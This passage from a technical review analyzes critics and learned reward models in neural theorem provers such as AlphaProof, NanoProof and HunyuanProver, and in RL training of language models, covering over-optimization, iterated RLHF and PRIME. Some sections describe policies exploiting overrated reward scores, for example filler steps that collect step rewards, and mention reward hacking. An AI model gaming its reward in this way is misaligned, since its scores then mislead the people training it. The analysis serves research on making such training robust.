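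This shows that a prover could compete with the best of its time without a critic. It doesn't show what a critic would have added to BFS-Prover, because the three systems also had different policies and training data. Such comparisons can easily reverse. A few months later, Liang and colleagues reached 72.5% with a critic, a policy of the same size and a smaller tactic budget, on a slightly corrected version of the benchmark. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* also reports that its critic found more deep proofs than best-first search did. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether BFS-Prover's result carries over to provers that split a proof into separate goals and train a critic.

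Even without a critic, a policy that guides its own search and learns from the proofs it finds can become increasingly confident in its habits. Xin and colleagues counter this by excluding from the training data any theorem that the policy can already prove by following its most confident tactics. They also avoid the doubtful negatives that Yang and colleagues describe by using only tactics that Lean rejected as negative examples.

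Experiments that remove the critic from a single system are more informative, but they disagree about its value.

| Experiment | Replacement for the critic | Removed from | With critic | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues, Equations | 0.5 for every undecided goal | Training and search | 78.1% | 65.6% |
| Lample and colleagues, Metamath validation | 0.5 for every undecided goal | Training and search | 68.6% | 64.8% |
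| Liang and colleagues, miniF2F | Random choice | Search only | 72.5% | 67.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, miniF2F | 0 for every state | Search only | 79.9% | 79.1% |

The effect of removing the critic depends heavily on what guides the search without it. Liang and colleagues replaced the critic with a random choice, while in REAP the policy's probabilities still guided the search.

The effect of removing the critic probably also depends on the search budget. With 32 attempts at each problem, REAP solved 188 problems at 512 search steps per attempt and only 195 at 8,192. Wang and colleagues switched the critic off at the larger budget, where the prover had plenty of search to make up for poor guidance. The same test at 512 steps would be more demanding. Of these experiments, only those by Lample and colleagues tested the critic's effect on training.

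### Training one part without the other

An older experiment, *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018), comes closest to separating the two parts. It used a first-order logic prover that chooses each step from a finite list instead of generating tactics. The policy and critic were separate models built from decision trees, so training one couldn't change the other through shared weights. In each of 20 rounds, the prover attempted the same 2,003 problems and then retrained on data from all earlier rounds.

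When the critic wasn't learned, a formula scored a state with n open goals as 0.95ⁿ. When the policy wasn't learned, all steps were equally likely at first.

| What was trained | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 770 |
| Critic only, best round | 856 |
| Policy only, best round | 1,087 |
| Both, last round | 1,235 |
| Both, then the critic from the critic-only run swapped in | 1,144 |
| Both, then the policy from the policy-only run swapped in | 1,182 |

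The two swaps show how much a mismatch between critic and policy reduces performance. The policy solved 91 fewer problems with a critic trained on a different policy's searches than with the critic trained alongside it. Part of that loss may be unrelated to the mismatch, because the critic-only run found fewer proofs and so gave its critic fewer successes to learn from.

A mismatched critic can still be useful. The policy from the policy-only run solved at most 1,087 problems with the formula, but it solved 1,182 when paired with a learned critic from another run.

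Neither single-part run collapsed, but the critic-only run peaked in round 7 and had fallen to 815 problems by round 20. This may be chance, or the critic may have been slowly getting worse on its own data. The policy-only run stayed at about 1,075 from round 9 onwards. In the joint run, the policy learned to imitate how often the search had tried each step, which the critic influenced, yet the number of proofs still rose to its highest level in the last round. Imitating a critic-guided search therefore doesn't have to ruin a policy, at least when the possible steps come from a fixed list.

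The policy-only run held the critic fixed while the policy trained, but that critic was a formula that counts goals. A learned critic relies on more specific patterns, which could stop holding as the policy changes or which the policy could exploit. No published experiment with a tactic-based prover appears to have frozen a learned critic while the policy kept training.

Some provers that write their proofs in Lean or Coq use the reverse arrangement, in which the policy is fixed while the critic learns. QEDCartographer does this. In *Compile to Compress*, the prover finishes training first, and the critic then repeatedly guides searches and learns from them. Because the prover no longer changes, comparing critics from successive rounds would isolate the critic's effect on its own training data. The search picks states at random but favors those with higher scores. A state that scores 3 points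 higher is about 20 times as likely to be picked, but no state has a probability of zero, so a state scored too low still has some chance of being picked and having its score corrected.

The missing experiment needs at least two training runs from the same starting point, one with a frozen critic and one with a critic that keeps learning. NanoProof would be a practical choice because Kripner and Straka have released its data, code and weights, and it used roughly a ninetieth of the computing power of HyperTree Proof Search. Its policy and critic share a network, so the run with the frozen critic would need a second copy of the network for scoring.

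## Reports from full training runs

Several groups have published reports of training a policy and a critic together over many rounds, some of them on millions of problems. The results show which training setups kept producing checked proofs, but usually not how much the critic contributed, because the policy, the critic and the set of open problems all changed during the same run.

None of these training schemes rewards the policy for high critic scores, so paid drift, one of the three feedback loops, doesn't arise. The other two, neglect and self-trained optimism, can arise, and most designs weaken one of them more than the other.

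### AlphaProof trains its critic on finished proofs

AlphaProof's policy and critic are two outputs of one network with 3 billion parameters. The critic predicts how many tactics remain in the longest branch of the proof. Hubert and colleagues keep the proofs and disproofs that the searches find, and they discard every failed attempt. Steps from those proofs and disproofs make up 90% of each training batch, and the other 10% comes from human proofs in Mathlib.

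This design rules out the critic becoming overoptimistic by training on its own scores, because the target for each state is a number of tactics in a checked proof. The human proofs also give the critic a fixed reference, which the critic in HyperTree Proof Search lacks. Each batch contains about 410 human steps from a set of 300,000, so each step appears roughly 1,400 times over a million batches. If the critic started to score every state as closer to a proof, training on these steps would counteract the shift.

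The drawback is that the critic scores every state the search expands but learns only from those in a finished proof. If a search expands 250 states and finds a proof with ten tactics, the critic gets ten training examples, and nothing checks its other 240 scores. If the search fails, nothing checks any of the 250. The critic could therefore fit its training data perfectly and still predict that dead ends are a few steps from a proof.

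The critic's training data is biased even among states that have proofs, because short proofs are easier to find. For example, in a family of states that look alike, 20% might have 6-tactic proofs that the search finds 90% of the time, while the other 80% have 30-tactic proofs that it finds 5% of the time. The average proof length would be about 25 tactics, but the average in the critic's training data would be only about 10.

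Disproofs fill little of this gap. In half of its attempts, AlphaProof tries to prove the negation of a problem, and a success trains the critic on how far the negation was from its proof. But this gives the critic no example that labels the original statement as hopeless. AlphaProof also chooses between proving and disproving only for whole problems. If a tactic turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5 mid-search, the prover doesn't switch to disproving the new goal.

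The effect on neglect is mixed. Failed searches produce no targets, so the critic never learns to give a goal a low score just because the goal went unexplored. But a score that is already too low stays too low until the prover finds proofs of that goal or similar ones.

### How much AlphaProof's search relies on the critic

The settings in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues suggest that the search depends heavily on these scores. AlphaProof's selection rule resembles that of HyperTree Proof Search, and both include an exploration bonus that depends on the policy's probabilities. But AlphaProof first raises those probabilities to the power 1/200, which makes them nearly equal. A tactic with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.997, and one with probability 0.005 gets 0.974. The policy proposes tactics six at a time, but its probabilities have little effect on which of the six the search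 pursues.

AlphaProof converts a predicted distance of n tactics into a value of 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. For an untried tactic, it adds 32 to the critic's predicted distance for the current state. Suppose the critic predicts a distance of 10, and the first tactic the search tries leads to a dead end. If the critic scores the dead end as though the whole route were five tactics long, that tactic gets a value of 0.99⁴ = 0.96, while each untried tactic gets 0.99⁴¹ = 0.66. If the critic gives similar scores further down, the exploration bonus offsets this gap only after nearly 100 visits. A first attempt at a training problem has 250 simulations (passes through the search).

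The search can also sample six more tactics for the same state, but with these settings it does so only after about 2,150 visits. Most short searches must therefore find a proof among the tactics the policy first proposed.

When a tactic leaves several goals, AlphaProof values it by the longest predicted branch, whereas HyperTree Proof Search multiplies the goals' predicted chances of being proved. Using the longest branch stops small errors from compounding across many goals, but it can hide a large error. Suppose one goal is ten tactics from a proof and the other is impossible, but the critic predicts five tactics for the impossible one. The ten-tactic branch sets the value, so the tactic looks as good as if the other goal had a five-tactic proof.

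Hubert and colleagues train the critic and policy in a shared network but weight the critic's loss at a thousandth of the policy's. Bad critic targets should therefore do less damage to the weights that the policy uses than they would under Lample and colleagues' setup, which weighted the training tasks equally.

### Choosing problems by their results

AlphaProof has a component called the matchmaker that chooses which of about 80 million problems to attempt, using only checked results. New problems and those with mixed results in recent attempts get full weight. The weight falls to 0.1 if a problem remains unsolved after eight attempts and to 0.001 after twelve successes in a row. AlphaProof doesn't retry disproved problems.

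Concentrating on problems with mixed results gives the critic a steady supply of new proofs, but it leaves fewer attempts for problems that may be failing because of neglect. The matchmaker partly makes up for this by raising a problem's simulation budget by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000 simulations, so a problem with eight recent failures gets about 880. A larger budget makes the search more likely to return to an underrated goal, which in the earlier example of neglect happened only after 91 visits to the goal's parent.

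For each of the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues train a specialized copy of the network. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and the copy trains on these and the original problem. This raised the solve rate on past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems from 43.7% to 58.3%, but took far more compute per problem.

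This training addresses distribution shift directly, because the critic learns from states close to those it will score. It resembles DAgger's first step, except that the new states come from variants of a problem as well as the problem itself. The policy trains on the same variants, so the improvement can't be credited to the critic alone.

### Why fewer simulations don't isolate the critic

AlphaProof needed less search as training went on. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved a smaller share even with far more simulations. Hubert and colleagues attribute this to the network guiding the search much better. But the network contains both the policy and the critic, and either could be responsible for the improvement.

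A better policy could produce a large gain without any change in the critic. Suppose a proof needs ten particular tactics in a row, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.1. If the search samples six tactics at each step, it has a 47% chance of drawing the right one each time, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of drawing all ten. If training raises the probability of each tactic to 0.4, those chances rise to 95% and 62%. A critic can't make up for a low probability, because it can't guide the search to a tactic that the policy never proposed. A weak policy could therefore explain the ceiling on the earlier versions' results, but so could a critic that kept sending the search into dead ends.

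To help separate the explanations, one could run the search with the final policy and an early critic, then with an early policy and the final critic, as in the experiment by Kaliszyk and colleagues. Since AlphaProof's policy and critic share an encoder, each combination would require running two whole networks.

The main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days. As it ran, the share of undecided training problems fell and results on held-out benchmarks improved, so any critic errors did not stop the system from learning to prove more. However, drift is a mismatch between critic scores and proofs, and these results track only proofs, so they don't show whether the scores rose faster than they should have.

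### NanoProof makes the missing tests affordable

NanoProof, released in October 2026, follows AlphaProof's design at a much smaller scale. It uses a 1-billion-parameter network, keeps only successful proofs and mixes in 10% supervised data. Kripner and Straka trained it with reinforcement learning for 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. They estimate that AlphaProof's reinforcement learning alone took about 17,000 times as much compute as the whole NanoProof project.

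Kripner and Straka ran this stage three times. The runs ended between 51.2% and 51.6% on the 244 validation problems of miniF2F, a difference of about one problem. A checkpoint from one of them solved 50.8% of the test problems with 16 attempts each. This is useful information for anyone planning an ablation, because a change that costs five or ten problems should stand out from the noise. (All three runs started from the same supervised model, so the spread doesn't include any variation from earlier training.)

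Two of NanoProof's additions affect the critic's work. The first removes unnecessary tactics from a proof before it enters the training data. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof of

x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i)

had 30 tactics, most of which rearranged terms back and forth, and three were enough. Without this step, the critic would have learned that the theorem was 30 tactics from a proof. It would also have trained on 27 more states, many of which the policy had no good reason to visit.

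The second addition, cycle detection, discards a tactic if it leads back to a goal already on the path from the theorem. In one run, this rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics. The check compares the text of goals, ignoring names, order and spacing, so it misses endless sequences such as 2 + x = 5, 3 + x = 6 and so on. In NanoProof, these sequences only use up the search budget, because unfinished searches provide no critic targets.

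Kripner and Straka didn't measure how many proofs either addition gained, and they acknowledge that they lacked the compute for proper ablations. The one technique they did ablate has more to do with the policy. The policy often samples the same tactic several times, which left 32% of states with fewer options than intended. Forcing more variety in the first token of each tactic raised the success rate by 2 percentage points when the search had only 16 simulations. Greater variety also works against neglect, because the search can't prove a goal it never generates.

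A university group could run the crossed test using the open release. NanoProof's final evaluation made up to 3,904 proof attempts (16 for each of 244 problems) in 11 hours on four accelerators. At that rate, comparing an early and a late round with 800 searches would take a little over two hours, and crossing ten rounds with ten critics would take about 56 hours. The group would also need saved models from several points in training, which it could produce by repeating the 45-hour run.

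Two details would complicate the test. NanoProof's critic predicts a distance, so drift would appear as shorter predicted distances without more proofs. The run may also have been too short for the policy to change enough to make the critic's predictions inaccurate. According to the published settings, it had 100 training steps, each with 100 new proof steps and two network updates, for a total of only 200 updates.

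ABEL, an earlier related system by Gloeckle and colleagues, used more compute than NanoProof but less than HyperTree Proof Search. It took the equivalent of 96 days on one Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 1,260 for HyperTree Proof Search. Kripner and Straka describe ABEL as an incremental improvement on HyperTree Proof Search, adapted to the current version of Lean. Its code and data remain closed.

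### Critics retrained in rounds

Other provers retrain the critic between rounds of search. Two from 2024 are no longer competitive with the best systems, but they show how the choice of training data affects this training loop.

Li, Du and colleagues (2024) built two critics in *HunyuanProver*. The first scores a state's chance of success. It is trained on every state in the search trees guided by the previous round's critic. A state's target is +1 if the search found a proof from it and −1 otherwise. The training data therefore include the dead ends that are missing from the data for AlphaProof's critic. The critic's own scores are never used in the targets, which prevents self-trained optimism. But a provable state gets −1 whenever the search didn't find a proof from it, as with the hard targets of Lample and colleagues, so the scheme is vulnerable to neglect.

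The second critic predicts the number of remaining tactics, up to 64, by repeatedly halving the range. If the range were 1–8, for example, it would identify 6 by choosing 5–8, then 5–6, then 6. The first choice counts most when the search compares two states, so the comparison depends mainly on whether a proof is near or far. Li and colleagues expected that to be easier to predict than the exact number.

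They tested three versions of the prover, numbered roughly by training round. The table shows how many of the 244 miniF2F test problems each version solved. The first column of results is for a search that uses no learned critic and instead ranks states by the probabilities the policy gave to its tactics.

| Version | Policy's probabilities | Distance critic | Success critic, with a different search |
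|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 149 | – | 152 |
| 14 | 153 | 160 | 162 |
| 16 | 158 | 167 | – |

The distance critic added seven solved problems in version 14 and nine in version 16. If the policy had been shifting toward proof states the critic scored poorly, that gain would probably have shrunk. However, two versions are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison tests the critic only during the final search, not its effect on training. The last column changes both the critic and the search method, so its result can't be attributed to either one alone.

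Li and colleagues warn that best-first search is vulnerable to the critic's biases because it relies only on the critic's score, always expanding the highest-scoring state. It also visits each state only once. Their other search method can return to a state to sample more tactics, and it gives a larger budget to states whose score differs greatly from that of some state below them, because such a gap suggests that the critic misjudged one of the two. This reduces the neglect of goals, but only those the search has already expanded.

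Li and colleagues also turned the last states of unfinished proofs into new problems. A goal that was barely explored in one search then becomes the starting point of another, so it has to be explored there. They did this to make the training data more varied, but it should also counteract the neglect of such goals.

The critic in *InternLM2.5-StepProver* learns from two kinds of comparison. Within a successful proof, later states should score higher than earlier ones. A state in the proof should also score higher than its siblings, the states that other tactics produced from the same parent but that didn't lead to a proof. The siblings give the critic examples of failure one step away from a successful path, but it gets none from deeper in failed branches.

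After several rounds, the developers used the critic to score every problem that remained unproved and continued with only the top half. This saved compute, since 98.5% of processor time had gone to problems that stayed unsolved. But it also means that the prover can neglect whole problems as well as single goals. If the critic underrates a provable problem, the prover stops trying it and so can't find the proof that would correct the score. AlphaProof's matchmaker avoids this because it relies on checked results and keeps returning to unsolved problems, though less often.

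Another choice works in the opposite direction. The developers searched for training proofs both with the critic and with ordinary best-first search, which ranks states by the policy's probabilities. Some training examples could therefore come from searches that the critic had not steered. They split the attempts on the benchmark evenly between the two methods, with these results on miniF2F:

| Total attempts per problem | Best-first search only | Half with the critic |
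|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| 64 | 59.2% | 63.8% |
| 256 | 59.4% | 65.9% |

Best-first search had almost stopped improving by 64 attempts, while the mixture continued to find new proofs. The critic may explain this, but two different search methods also make different mistakes, so a less accurate critic could have provided some of the same variety. The developers say the lack of a stable way to measure critics made theirs hard to improve.

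*Compile to Compress* (April 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its policy, which repairs failed proofs, stays fixed while the critic learns. The critic first trains on data from a search that picks attempts at random, so no earlier critic could have distorted that data. In later rounds, it trains on data from searches guided by the latest critic.

The later searches reduce neglect by giving every attempt some probability of selection, but that probability can be tiny. Suppose one failed attempt is easy to repair, but the critic scores it 3 points below all the others. If it is available from the start and the budget is 256 attempts, a random search would choose it about five times on average, while the critic-guided search would choose it 0.3 times. The critic-guided search therefore has roughly a one in four chance of trying it at all. The search is guaranteed to reach every attempt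 eventually only if the budget is unlimited. The critic's training labels can add to the neglect, since they rank even fixable failed attempts below a fresh start.

The next table compares random and critic-guided selection for the larger prover. The first column shows the original model, Goedel-Prover-V2, before it learned to repair proofs.

| Benchmark | Original model | Repairs, random selection | Repairs, guided by critic |
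|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test | 84.4% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 14.7% | 30.3% | 34.4% |
| PutnamBench, 256 attempts | 41 problems | 104 problems | 110 problems |

Training the policy to repair its mistakes accounts for most of the improvement on the two harder benchmarks, and the critic adds a little more. With 64 attempts on PutnamBench, random and guided selection both solved 63 problems. The critic helped most on MathOlympiadBench, where it raised the number of problems solved by 15 out of 360.

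### A prover can get stuck without a critic

Even a prover without a critic can settle into a narrow style of proof. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that progress on BFS-Prover-V2, the successor to BFS-Prover, slowed after several rounds, which they attribute to an entrenched style of proof. The policy was good at solving problems in particular ways but no longer found the approaches that harder problems needed.

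Their remedy is to retrain the prover periodically:

1. Use the current prover to solve all the earlier problems again, which often gives shorter proofs.
2. Discard most of the steps, including those the policy finds obvious and those it finds very surprising.
3. Replace the old training data with what remains, and train a new policy from a general pretrained model.

The new policy performs worse at first but overtakes the old one once it resumes searching and learning. Each reset changes the proofs, the selection of steps and the network's weights, so the rising curve doesn't show which change matters.

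The same procedure could help a prover with a critic. Solving old problems again would replace outdated distances, and a fresh network would not inherit inflated scores that its training data no longer supports. But if the old critic guided the new searches, they could still miss the same goals, so at least some searches would have to run without it to reduce this neglect.

Changing what the policy generates can also get training past a plateau. In *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, a policy trained online divides its proofs into lemmas. The success rate of models that write an entire proof at once falls exponentially with the proof's length. Dividing the proofs made training more exploratory, and it kept improving where it had otherwise stalled.

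### Where critic-guided provers stand in late 2026

As of late 2026, strong provers exist both with and without a learned critic. Many of those without one are large language models that write a complete proof, often after a long passage of informal reasoning, and revise it if Lean reports errors. The table shows results on the miniF2F test problems. Kripner and Straka collected most of these results.

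| Prover | Learned critic in the search | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, with training on each problem | Yes | 99.6% |
| Seed-Prover | No | 99.6% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, with a planner | No | 95.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 attempts | No | 88.1% |
| NanoProof | Yes | 50.8% |

The table can't measure the value of a critic because the budgets, model sizes and benchmark versions differ too much. It does show that a prover can reach the top of this benchmark with or without one. The planner in BFS-Prover-V2, a general language model that divides a theorem into smaller goals, made a large difference, as the same prover solved 86.1% without it.

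Systems' scores differ more on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. On the leaderboard in *Compile to Compress* from April 2026, Aleph had solved 668 problems with its largest budget, Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581, and Hilbert 462. All three combine powerful language models with a lot of computation. The critic-guided prover from the same paper solved 110, the best result for a model of about 32 billion parameters.

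Kripner and Straka regard it as an open question whether search with a small model can match a large language model at equal compute. They also suggest that the strongest approach may combine informal reasoning with search that uses Lean's feedback.

*Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, describes a tree search over Lean tactics in which one model serves as both policy and critic, with only a short marker in the input to select the task. The model takes as input the tactic state, the proof so far and, if there is one, an informal proof. A separate reasoning process can pass smaller goals to this search. The informal proof may help the critic with unfamiliar states, since it indicates where the argument should go. For example, the critic would more easily recognize a goal like 2 + x = 5 as a mistake if the informal proof never mentioned an arbitrary x.

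*LeanMarathon* (2026) compared its system for formalizing research papers with Aristotle on two papers about Erdős problems. On the first, Aristotle ran for 40 hours and produced 751 lines of Lean with two gaps, while LeanMarathon completed the formalization in 8,513 lines. On the second, Aristotle ran for 24 hours and left the only theorem in its file unproved, while LeanMarathon again finished. Aristotle's two gaps were at the most difficult arguments in the first paper. Formalizing these long arguments probably depends more on how a system plans and divides the work than on how well its critic ranks individual tactic states.

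## Experiments in which a learned score is the reward

The provers described so far use critic scores to guide search, while their policies learn mainly from checked proofs. The clearest evidence about rewarding a policy for high scores comes from language models that follow instructions or solve mathematics problems in ordinary prose.

In most of these experiments, the score comes from a reward model, a network that assigns a number to an answer or part of one. Like a critic, a reward model can become stale.

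### Measuring over-optimization

Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the true quality of the answers improves only at first and then often declines. Researchers call this over-optimization. The equivalent in a prover is policy drift that the critic rewards.

Detecting over-optimization requires a measure of true quality, and human judgments of thousands of answers are expensive. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a substitute for the human judges, a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the training data for a much smaller reward model, the policy trains against the smaller model, and the gold model then grades the policy's answers. Over-optimization shows up as a gold score that falls while the smaller model's score keeps rising.

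### Retraining the reward model over four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used this setup to test whether retraining the reward model solves the problem. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model learned from these choices. The policy then trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps. Most settings had eight runs with different random seeds, far more than the single runs common in theorem proving.

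They tracked how far the policy had moved with the KL divergence, which is the average of

log (probability of an answer under the new policy / its probability under the old one)

over the new policy's answers. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, and it ended up below zero. For an answer of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, a divergence of 200 means that the new policy makes each token about 2.2 times as likely as the old one did. Training included a penalty for moving away, but a weak one. At a divergence of 200, it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward.

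Retraining helped a great deal. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence in every test that started from a fresh policy, however the data or reward models were combined. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed each round but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round.

Keeping the preference data from all rounds worked best, probably in part because the last reward model then had about 4,000 comparisons to learn from instead of 1,000. When Wolf and colleagues mixed old and new data but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than with the newest data alone.

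This finding may not carry over to critics, because a critic's old targets go out of date as the prover improves. The gold model's preferences don't change with the policy, so old comparisons remain correct.

The choice of starting policy also mattered. The most reliable method discarded the trained policy after each round and restarted from the original one. When the policy was carried over between rounds, it over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model kept receiving new data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied. Restarting from a mixture of the old and new weights produced steady improvement but could not restore the runs that had over-optimized most.

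Online provers such as HyperTree Proof Search keep training the same policy throughout. This is less dangerous when the policy learns only from checked proofs, but a prover with learned rewards would have the same starting condition as the method that failed here. BFS-Prover-V2 resets its policy periodically, which is closer to the method that worked.

Wolf and colleagues also connect their experiment to the theory of performative prediction. A small change in the reward model can lead training to a very different policy, so the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not guarantee that repeated rounds will converge.

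### Rewards for single steps

Rewarding each step of a solution gives the policy more feedback, but also more scores to exploit. The usual practice is to add up the scores of all later steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that this also adds up the errors, so the policy can gain reward from steps that the reward model overrates. For example, a sound solution with five steps scored at 0.8 each receives a total of 4, while one with twenty filler steps scored at 0.3 each receives 6.

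Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, describe PRIME, a method that scores every token but needs no labels for single steps. Its reward model is itself a language model. The reward for a token y is

r(y) = β · log (probability of y under the reward model / probability of y under a fixed reference model),

with β = 0.05. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The rewards of all tokens add up to a score for the whole answer. Training pushes that score up if the final answer is right and down if it is wrong, and the credit for single tokens follows from this.

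If v is the total reward up to a given point in the answer, each token's reward is the change in v, which is the form that potential-based shaping requires. But PRIME does not set the final v to zero, so the policy receives the reward model's score for the finished answer.

The policy also gets an exact reward of 1 for a right answer to a mathematics problem. This limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't rule it out. In the simplest version of the method, a wrong answer that the reward model scores at 2 receives a total reward of 2, while a right answer scored at 0.5 receives 1.5.

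### A fixed reward model against an updated one

PRIME provides one of the most direct measurements of a stale scorer. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on 500,000 extra examples, then used it in two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter policy. They kept the reward model fixed in one run and continued training it on the policy's latest answers in the other. They then tested how often each version scored a right answer above a wrong one.

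The fixed reward model was highly accurate at first but gradually became less accurate as the policy trained, while the updated one became more accurate. The policy trained with the updated reward model also did better. The fixed model's decline may be partly due to a change in the test problems. The test only uses problems that the policy gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, and these problems get harder as the policy improves. However, the updated model improved despite the same kind of shift.

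The measurement shows a loss of accuracy, which is not quite the same as drift. It doesn't show whether the average score rose while the share of correct answers fell, and the policy's exact reward would have worked against such a fall.

A reward model with no prior reward training did even better. In the best run, it began as a copy of the starting policy, initially gave every token a reward of zero, and learned only from the policy's own answers. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra examples hurt because other language models had written them. If they are right, this would be a reason to train a theorem prover's reward model on failed attempts by the current policy rather than on a larger set from other provers.

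The PRIME paper also tested how up to date the reward model has to be. Normally, PRIME scores each batch of answers before the reward model learns from that batch. Updating the reward model first made the scores more accurate, but the policy learned about equally well. Using a reward model that was one update behind therefore did little harm, unlike keeping it fixed for a whole run.

After 240 training steps, a policy trained on both learned and exact rewards averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained only on exact outcomes. Learned rewards can thus be useful when they are combined with an exact reward and the reward model is updated as the policy changes.

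### Training both models together

*RL Tango* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train both a generator and the scorer, called the verifier. Both are language models. The generator solves a problem in steps, and the verifier writes a judgment of each step and of the whole solution. Training rewards the verifier if its overall judgment matches the exact check of the final answer.

The generator receives an exact reward for the final answer. For each of its K steps, it also receives +1/K or −1/K, depending on the verifier's judgment. Dividing by K removes the advantage of adding filler steps, since the step rewards cannot add up to more than 1. In the main experiment, the verifier's part of the training signal started at a weight of 10% and later fell to 0.1% to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

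With models of about 7 billion parameters, the generator averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO, a common training method without a verifier. GRPO samples several answers to a problem and compares the reward of each with the group's average. The generator matched GRPO's 200-step result in 60 training steps, but this count leaves out the compute used to train the verifier and have it judge every solution.

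The evidence on keeping the verifier fixed comes from a much simpler test, in which models with 1.5 billion parameters joined the last letters of the words in a list. With a fixed verifier, the generator made no progress for its first 20 steps. It improved once the verifier's weight had fallen, but still finished below the version with no verifier. Training both the generator and the verifier gave the best result.

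That is evidence against rewarding a policy with poor scores, but weak evidence about staleness, because the fixed verifier was inaccurate from the start and its accuracy changed only slightly as the generator trained. In PRIME, by contrast, the fixed reward model started out accurate and got worse.

Early in joint training, most solutions were wrong, so the verifier learned to answer "incorrect" every time. *RL Tango* prevents this by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution. If a batch has 16 right solutions and 240 wrong ones, each right one counts about 3.9 times as much as a wrong one. A critic trained on failed proof searches would face a similar imbalance, and a far worse one on hard theorems.

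*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) rewards the policy with a learned reward model because a rule-based program that compares final answers missed many correct ones. The program was right in 345 of the 360 cases where it called an answer correct, but it recognized only 345 of 549 correct answers and often failed on answers in an unusual format. The reward model sees the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and *Cooper* updates both the reward model and the policy at every step.

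Each update of the reward model uses a solution that the rule accepts. Another language model alters the solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the reward model is trained to score the original higher. The positive examples change with the policy, but the negative examples don't include the policy's own mistakes. If the policy starts producing a kind of wrong solution that the reward model overrates, the rule keeps it out of the positive examples, but no training example directly teaches the reward model to score it lower. AlphaProof's critic has a similar gap because it is never trained on failed searches.

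Hong and colleagues report better results than with either the rule or a fixed reward model, but they highlight a gain of only 0.54% in average accuracy, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The case for this method is also weaker in Lean, because the proof checker accepts a valid proof however unusual its style. A finished proof therefore needs no learned judge, except perhaps when checking it takes too long.

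### When the critic is a baseline

A critic can also harm training without any reward for high scores. PRIME allows an unusually close comparison, because Cui and colleagues used the same kind of reward model both ways. Write R for the exact outcome, v(now) for the score of the answer so far and v(end) for the score of the finished answer. As a baseline, the training signal for a token is

R − v(now).

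As a reward, it is

R + v(end) − v(now).

The two differ only in v(end), the part that the policy can increase by writing answers that the reward model scores highly. The next table shows the average over the seven benchmarks after 240 steps.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| R alone | 36.0% |
| R minus the score of a separately trained critic | 35.8% |
| R − v(now) | 36.6% |
| R + v(end) − v(now) | 37.8% |

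The two baselines made little difference, and the reward version was slightly ahead, by 1.2 points. That lead grows to about 3 points without the 2024 AIME, a benchmark of only 30 problems, on which the policy trained with R − v(now) solved five and the one trained with the reward solved two. Each version had one run. The reward model kept learning throughout, so the experiment did not test a stale one.

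A baseline becomes more dangerous when training replaces part of the outcome with the critic's later scores. PPO, a standard training method, often does this through a setting called λ. With no reward until the end and no discounting, the signal for a token is

δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …,

where δ₀ is the change in the critic's score after that token, δ₁ the change after the next one, and so on. The last term uses R in place of a next score. At λ = 1, everything cancels except R − v(now). At λ = 0.95, the outcome has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end, and the critic's scores determine almost everything.

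Suppose a badly initialized critic lowers its score by 0.01 with every token because the answer is getting longer. At λ = 0.95, a token far from the end then gets a signal of about −0.01/0.05 = −0.2, even if the final answer is right. If the current score is 0.1, stopping immediately with a wrong answer gives a less negative signal of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The policy would learn to stop early and lose the long solutions that hard problems require, perhaps before the critic learned to correct its scores.

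This kind of collapse would look different from paid drift in a training log. In the example, the critic's scores fall with length and the success rate also drops, so nobody would mistake the failure for progress. The remedies also differ. Setting λ to 1, or training the critic before the policy starts to change, would remove or reduce the false penalty, but neither would help if the policy were earning a reward for v(end).

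### Step rewards computed by Lean

Lean can check single tactics without a learned scorer, and its result for a tactic in a given state doesn't change as the policy trains. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* builds rewards from these results for a model that writes whole proofs. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the first faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Training subtracts the share of successful attempts at the theorem from each score and adds the result to the usual outcome reward.

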